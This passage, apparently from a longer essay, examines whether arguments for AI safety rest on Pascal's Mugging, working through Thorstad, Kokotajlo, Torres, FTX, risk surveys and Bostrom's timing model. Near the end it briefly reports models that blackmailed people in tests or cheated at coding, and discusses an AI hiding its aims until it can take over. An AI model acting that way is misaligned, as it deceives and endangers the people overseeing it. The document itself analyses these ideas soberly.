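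Beckstead's larger figure requires the risk of extinction to fall eventually. He expected it to fall sharply if our descendants settled space, and thought that better surveillance technology or political institutions might make it extremely small. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for this century and the next four, then drops to one in 100 million. Humanity has about a 41% chance of surviving the four later centuries and can then expect to last roughly 100 million centuries more, so the one-in-a-million cut in risk adds about 4,100 years to its expected future. If the dangerous period lasts for 20 more centuries instead of four, the cut adds about 115 years. The size of the future therefore matters much less than whether humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and how soon it will end.

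A higher estimate of today's risk makes the problem look more urgent, but it also implies a shorter expected future unless the risk later falls by many orders of magnitude. Some people with the most alarming estimates expect it to fall because, for example, a safe and very capable AI could protect humanity from all other threats. But they need to argue for this separately, because a large estimate of the future population isn't evidence for it.

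Thorstad made a related criticism of Bostrom's 2013 calculation, in which lowering existential risk by 10^−8 saves 100 million of the 10^16 people who might live on Earth over the next billion years. The reduction sounds tiny. But it refers to the total risk over ten million centuries, and even a 10^−8 chance of surviving all of them requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8

so r can't be more than about 1.8 in a million per century. Someone who puts this century's risk at 20% would have to cut it by a factor of 100,000 and keep it there. Thorstad also doubted that future populations would be as large as the available space and energy allow, given how far birth rates have fallen in rich countries.

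Greaves and MacAskill's view doesn't depend entirely on preventing extinction. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues for also improving the futures in which humanity survives, since these could still fall far short of what is possible. Beckstead recommended something close to this in 2013. Thorstad's arithmetic applies here too. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only 3.2 centuries after the present one, so making every later century 1% better is worth only about 3% of the value of one century.

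### Seat belts, votes and muggers

In 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a philosophy graduate student, wrote a five-part series on the EA Forum about whether someone who refuses the mugger should also refuse to fund work on existential risk. He imagined the mugger and an existential risk charity each asking for $5. The mugger promises to save 10^10^10^10 lives, while the charity has a tiny chance of preventing extinction and saving perhaps 10^40 lives.

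Kokotajlo plotted the possible outcomes of an action by how likely and how valuable they were. As you include stranger possibilities, their value usually grows faster than their probability shrinks, as de Blanc's theorem would suggest. This applies to buying malaria nets as well as to paying the mugger, because there is a tiny chance that a genie will reward people who buy nets. So anyone who wants to compare ordinary actions needs a way to limit the influence of the strangest outcomes, whether or not they care about the far future.

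Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, including thresholds and ceilings. Kokotajlo argued that it is hard to find one that rules out mainstream work on existential risk without also ruling out voting, wearing a seat belt or building safer nuclear reactors. In each case, a single action has a small chance of preventing something terrible, but that chance is far larger than the one in Pascal's Mugging. He thought it naive to call longtermists victims of Pascal's Mugging, and equally naive to say that a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of preventing extinction should take priority over everything else.

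One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested a way to tell when a chance is too small for the comparison with seat belts to justify acting on it. Suppose humanity spends $70 billion over 20 years on reducing existential risk, enough for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving humanity, together they have a good chance of succeeding, and the reader thought the money would be well spent. Kokotajlo shared the intuition and suggested replacing expected value in general with a rule of following policies that will probably work. If each grant's chance is one in a trillion, all ten million have only about a one-in-100,000 chance together, and the comparison with seat belts no longer supports funding them.

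## Whether the case for AI safety still needs astronomical numbers, 2015–2026

In the summer of 2015, Dylan Matthews, a journalist at the news site Vox, attended an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprinted the opening of his article. Matthews liked the movement but worried that it was drifting from global poverty, where he thought it had started, towards paying for computer science research. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his suspicion that effective altruism's ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members".

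Matthews had asked people at the conference whether anyone could really reduce the risk from AI. Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, quotes the common response that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of success beats fighting poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews answered with the example of a wizard who says that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. However little you believe him, 10^52 lives multiplied by your tiny probability is still far more than $10 could do anywhere else.

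Yudkowsky had been telling his colleagues to drop this argument since at least 2011, and people were still making it four years later.

### How many zeros?

Matthews also objected that the probabilities were made up. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk of extinction by 10^−17, which would make it a brilliant donation if 10^52 lives are at stake, or by something like 10^−66, which would make it worthless. He didn't believe anyone could tell which figure was closer to the truth.

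In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander described a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries him off. In the same story, a meteorite hits him, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, Trump and Sanders tie in the presidential election, and he wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for these events and got 10^−65. By that estimate, anyone who puts the chance that a donation to AI safety helps at 10^−66 is claiming that the donation is ten times less likely to help than the whole story is to happen.

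This is a good argument against choosing 10^−66 arbitrarily, but it doesn't give someone who cares only about living people a good reason to donate. At 10^−17 per $1,000, even $1 billion would save, on average, less than a tenth of one life among the seven billion people alive in 2015. Alexander wrote that the AI risk movement didn't depend on such arguments or use them very often, but his reply defended the version that does need 10^52 lives. It also assumed that the donation would help, though it might do harm.

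Ryan Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, tried to make the case for AI safety without relying on those lives. He pointed out that MIRI had rejected Pascal's Mugging years before. He thought Matthews had given reasons to be uncertain about AI research, but no reason to put its chance of success below even one in a hundred. Carey wrote that someone who is merely uncertain should guess "somewhere closer to 50%".

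That is too generous. Someone can be unsure whether a plan will work and still give it a 1% chance, and a plan with five uncertain steps, each with a 50% chance of working, has about a 3% chance of success. But 3% is far larger than 10^−17, so Carey's main point stands.

Carey also borrowed an argument from Yudkowsky that gives future generations modest weight. If each of the next dozen generations matters a tenth as much as the present one, together they matter slightly more than everyone alive today (12 × 0.1 = 1.2). Counting them roughly doubles what is at stake, rather than multiplying it by 10^42.

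A commenter who had attended the conference confirmed that people there had reasoned as Matthews described. Carey answered that if the arguments annoyed even people at such an event, "probably people ought to stop using them".

### Torres and the "numbers game"

Matthews had criticised the movement as a sympathiser. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had spent several months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, became a much harsher critic. In a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, Torres accused longtermists of "reducing morality to an abstract numbers game".

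Torres asked readers to imagine Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. The first saves a million living people. The second raises the chance that 10^14 future people will exist by a millionth of one percentage point. Since 10^14 × 10^−8 is also a million, the two philosophers would have to toss a coin to choose between the buttons, which Torres hoped readers would not do.

The arithmetic is right, and the example shows clearly what people must accept if they hold the total view. Torres then argued that such sums lead longtermists to neglect climate change. Warming that kills billions but leaves civilisation able to recover is a small loss compared with 10^58 future lives, and Torres feared that rich people would find this conclusion convenient.

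But the essay also reports Toby Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe, which are 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. If either catastrophe killed everyone, the expected deaths among people now alive would be about 800 million from AI and 8 million from climate change. On those estimates, AI is the greater threat of extinction even if future people count for nothing. Counting future lives shrinks the importance of everything short of extinction, such as famine and displacement. Torres's objection to that is serious, and someone who worries about AI for the sake of people now alive can agree with it.

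Torres published a longer essay in Aeon that autumn. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, a post on the EA Forum, complained of selective quotation. Torres had quoted Bostrom's advice to treat reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four" but left out the opening words, which limit the advice to standard utilitarians. The omission matters because Bostrom gave people with other views different advice in the same paper.

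### FTX

Torres had also warned that people who believe the stakes are cosmic may be willing to use "extraordinary means". Many readers thought they saw an example in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed after using its customers' money to cover the debts of a related trading firm. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's best-known donor. His charitable fund, which Nick Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised, gave heavily to work on the long-run future. The fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse.

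Eight months earlier, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Bankman-Fried in an interview about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected value by 2%. After ten rounds it has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840. In Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma, maximizing expected value also means taking bets until death is almost certain, but Yudkowsky had found that conclusion hard to accept.

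It is hard to say how far this attitude contributed to the fraud. At the trial in 2023, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view. Her testimony is evidence of the ethics he professed, but many people have misused customers' money without any theory of value, and this fraud didn't depend on a tiny probability of a vast reward.

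After FTX collapsed in November 2022, prominent effective altruists publicly rejected maximising. MacAskill pointed to passages in his own book and in Ord's that already ruled out doing harm for the greater good. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky's essay "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous" had argued that nobody knows well enough what to maximise, and that the movement had mostly stayed decent because its members were moderate people who didn't follow the idea all the way. After the collapse, his view sounded more like the movement's official position than a personal worry.

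So the collapse gave people a strong reason to repeat a norm that already existed. It also linked two rules that are easy to confuse, one against lying or stealing for a good cause and one against staking everything on a long shot, which even a perfectly honest donor can do.

### The TESCREAL paper

In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru broadened the criticism to a set of overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity. They call these movements "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their argument. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition", and argue that the people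 building it use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label explains anything. The label covers both people who are racing to build AGI and people who want governments to ban it.

The paper's approach doesn't settle the question of large numbers, because a belief with an ugly history can still be true. What early AGI enthusiasts thought about heredity has no bearing on whether AGI is likely to kill people. The history is more useful as a warning about sources, since many of the people who estimate the danger from AI belong to the same small circles, and some make their living from building it.

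### Probabilities that are not tiny

Defenders of AI safety now usually reply that their case differs from Pascal's Wager because the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. People often plan around a 10% chance. If the engineers working on a new aircraft gave it a 10% chance of crashing, it would be reasonable for a passenger to worry.

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023. According to the group's *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of a question about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

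Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such surveys distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The way a survey asks its questions may also affect the results. According to the blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), published by Intelligibberish, very few researchers brought up the apocalypse when a University College London survey asked them open questions instead of having them estimate the probability of a disaster someone else had described.

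The two results are less contradictory than they look. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may well mention misinformation first when asked an open question about what worries them, because misinformation is already here. Questions that ask for a probability instead measure what number people give when pressed, and many of them may never have thought about it before.

Intelligibberish adds that only 21% of the experts in a survey had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gather resources. The experts who knew the theory were the most worried. This may be because the theory is convincing, or because people who are already worried are more likely to read about it.

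People who work on the risk often put it well above 5%. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety was a 25% chance that humanity would die out or be permanently disempowered before 2100. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

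These numbers show that people who worry about AI aren't privately relying on odds of one in a quadrillion, but they can't establish that the true risk is 5% or 10%, because there is no record to check the forecasters against. Knowing how a neural network works is also a different skill from predicting what governments and companies will do with it. Even with a perfect estimate of the danger, a donor would still have to guess whether research can reduce it.

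A critic who mentions Pascal may mean the chance that the future will hold 10^52 lives, rather than the chance of extinction. Thorstad showed that a high risk of extinction makes such a vast future less likely unless the danger soon passes. Citing a 10% risk of extinction is therefore a good reply to someone who calls AI risk negligible, but a poor one to someone who doubts that it outweighs all other problems combined.

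EA Forum users were still arguing in late 2025 about how small a probability must be before acting on it counts as Pascal's Mugging. As with Yudkowsky's "medium probability" rule, the answer depends on whether the threshold applies to the danger, to a whole research programme or to a single donation.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

A newer line of criticism disputes the large probabilities assigned to AI catastrophe, rather than the reliance on tiny ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year. All three critics founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they begin the essay by saying that people accuse them of working towards the destruction of the world. They have an obvious interest in whether AI is judged dangerous, as does anyone whose career depends on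 the danger being real.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI with today's methods gives it strange goals that nobody chose, and that a sufficiently capable AI would kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that the theory makes no testable predictions about weaker systems. They say that, under the theory, a chatbot's bad behavior confirms its alien motives, while good behavior proves little because its makers trained it to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone, which is possible but would be silly to believe without specific evidence.

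They also looked at the cases of bad behaviour that the book's online appendix offers as evidence, such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated at coding. These faults seemed recognisably human to them, so they counted the cases as evidence against alien motives. One reader replied that this hardly matters, because a human with superhuman powers and ordinary selfishness would be dangerous too.

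The cookie comparison is weaker than it seems. People trust colleagues because they have long experience with human beings, who almost never poison each other. They have no such experience with machines more capable than their makers. But if friendly behaviour is almost no evidence of a system's motives, Yudkowsky and Soares need to name some other observation that would count against their theory.

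The two sides also disagree about whether engineers will get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers have to solve the problem before an AI becomes powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AIs are like Microsoft, too powerful for anyone to simply switch off but unable to take over the world. Problems with these AIs would show up while people could still fix them, much as developers made language models more obedient by releasing them and correcting what went wrong.

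That works for faults people can see. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them. Such a system would produce little ordinary evidence of those aims during the middle period, so the charge of unfalsifiability has some force in this case.

Karnofsky complained in 2010 that arguments for existential risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts were. Barnett and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about an argument that uses no astronomical numbers. Removing the figure of 10^38 lives from the case for AI safety therefore doesn't make the case well supported. If the theory is untestable, any probability is a guess, whether it is 0.01%, 5% or 95%.

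### What $1 billion would have to achieve

How much does a donor need to believe before AI safety looks like a good use of money? Suppose that $1 billion of work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives

in expectation, at $1,250 each. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for malaria nets works out at about $4,000 per life, so the AI work is roughly three times better without counting anybody unborn.

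The table repeats the sum for smaller effects. The last column adds Bostrom's lowest estimate from 2013, which is 10^16 future lives.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Living people saved | Cost per living person | Cost per life, with 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $1,250 | a tenth of a cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $12,500 | 1 cent |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $125 million | $100 |

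At a one-in-a-billion chance of success, the work looks cheap per life saved only if it counts a very large number of future lives. If humanity can expect 10^14 more lives, the work costs $10,000 per life saved, and malaria nets still save lives for less.

For somebody who counts only people alive today, spending $1 billion on safety research breaks even if it lowers the absolute risk from AI by about 1 in 32,000. If the total risk is 5%, that is about one part in 1,600 of it. This seems a modest requirement, but so small a reduction is impossible to measure, and some safety research might speed up dangerous AI instead. The disagreement is then about what research can achieve, which AI researchers can debate without first agreeing on how many people could live in the distant future.

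People may still disagree about whether to count possible future lives. In *Debating myself*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky described feeling "conflicted" over whether preventing extinction is as good as saving 625 quadrillion lives, an estimate of how many people could ever be born.

### Bostrom counts only the living

Leaving out future people affects both the price of a life and how long humanity should wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much it changes the wait. He considers only people who already exist, as he did in part of "Astronomical Waste" (2003), and asks when they should want superintelligence.

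His simplest model has two options, which are to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. If nobody launches it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that constant rate people would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

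(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

The 97% is the risk at which people would live about as long on average whether or not superintelligence is launched. At that risk, launching gives each person a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of dying today, for an average of 42 years. Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting that much risk, and the 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

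Nor does anyone face a choice between now and never. In the next model people can wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but some of them die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. Bostrom's formula then gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
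| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest waits, about a decade, come when research moves at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths if research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast. In 2003, Bostrom had calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

The launch risks in the table are so high partly because the model simplifies death rates. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. Real deaths come mostly in old age, and Bostrom reports 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. A short delay would therefore mean about a third as many deaths as the model assumes. With 0.8% in the formula and the risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until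 the risk falls to about 6%, instead of 19%. Over a longer wait, the present population would age and its death rate would rise, which would push that figure back up.

Bostrom then considers more complicated versions of his model. If people care less about distant years, they should usually wait longer. If life after superintelligence is much better than life now, they should wait less. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours speed, because the old and the sick have little to lose and can't wait. In his models, it is often best to hurry to AGI and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system.

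He doesn't present this as policy advice. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing the work into secret military projects, and he leaves the interests of future generations for a later paper.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, whose views on AI owe a lot to Bostrom, was appalled by Bostrom's argument for racing ahead with AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the argument's focus on existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom answer objections by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which calculation they publish first, particularly when the second may come too late to matter.

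Philosophers often explore a view without endorsing it, and Bostrom's title does mention "existing people". But he doesn't word his preferred comparison, to a patient who needs risky surgery, as a conclusion that holds only on one view. Readers who remember the surgery and the 170,000 daily deaths may forget that the conclusion depends on that view.

Häggström's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and many of them want humanity to continue. Bostrom discusses concern only for people who are already alive, and he thinks it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. Nothing cancels out concern for people not yet born. Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000.

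Bostrom notes in a footnote that x could also stand for the share of people who die, rather than the chance that everyone does. The simple model ignores this difference. It treats a 97% chance of extinction as equal to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% very long lives. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival has a reason to think the first is worse, since it will probably leave nobody alive.

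A careful person with only a modest wish for there to be people in the year 3000 would wait longer than the times given in Bostrom's tables, even without counting 10^38 future lives, though the tables can't be used to work out how much longer.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent". A surgeon needs the patient's permission, and here the patient is everyone on Earth. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.
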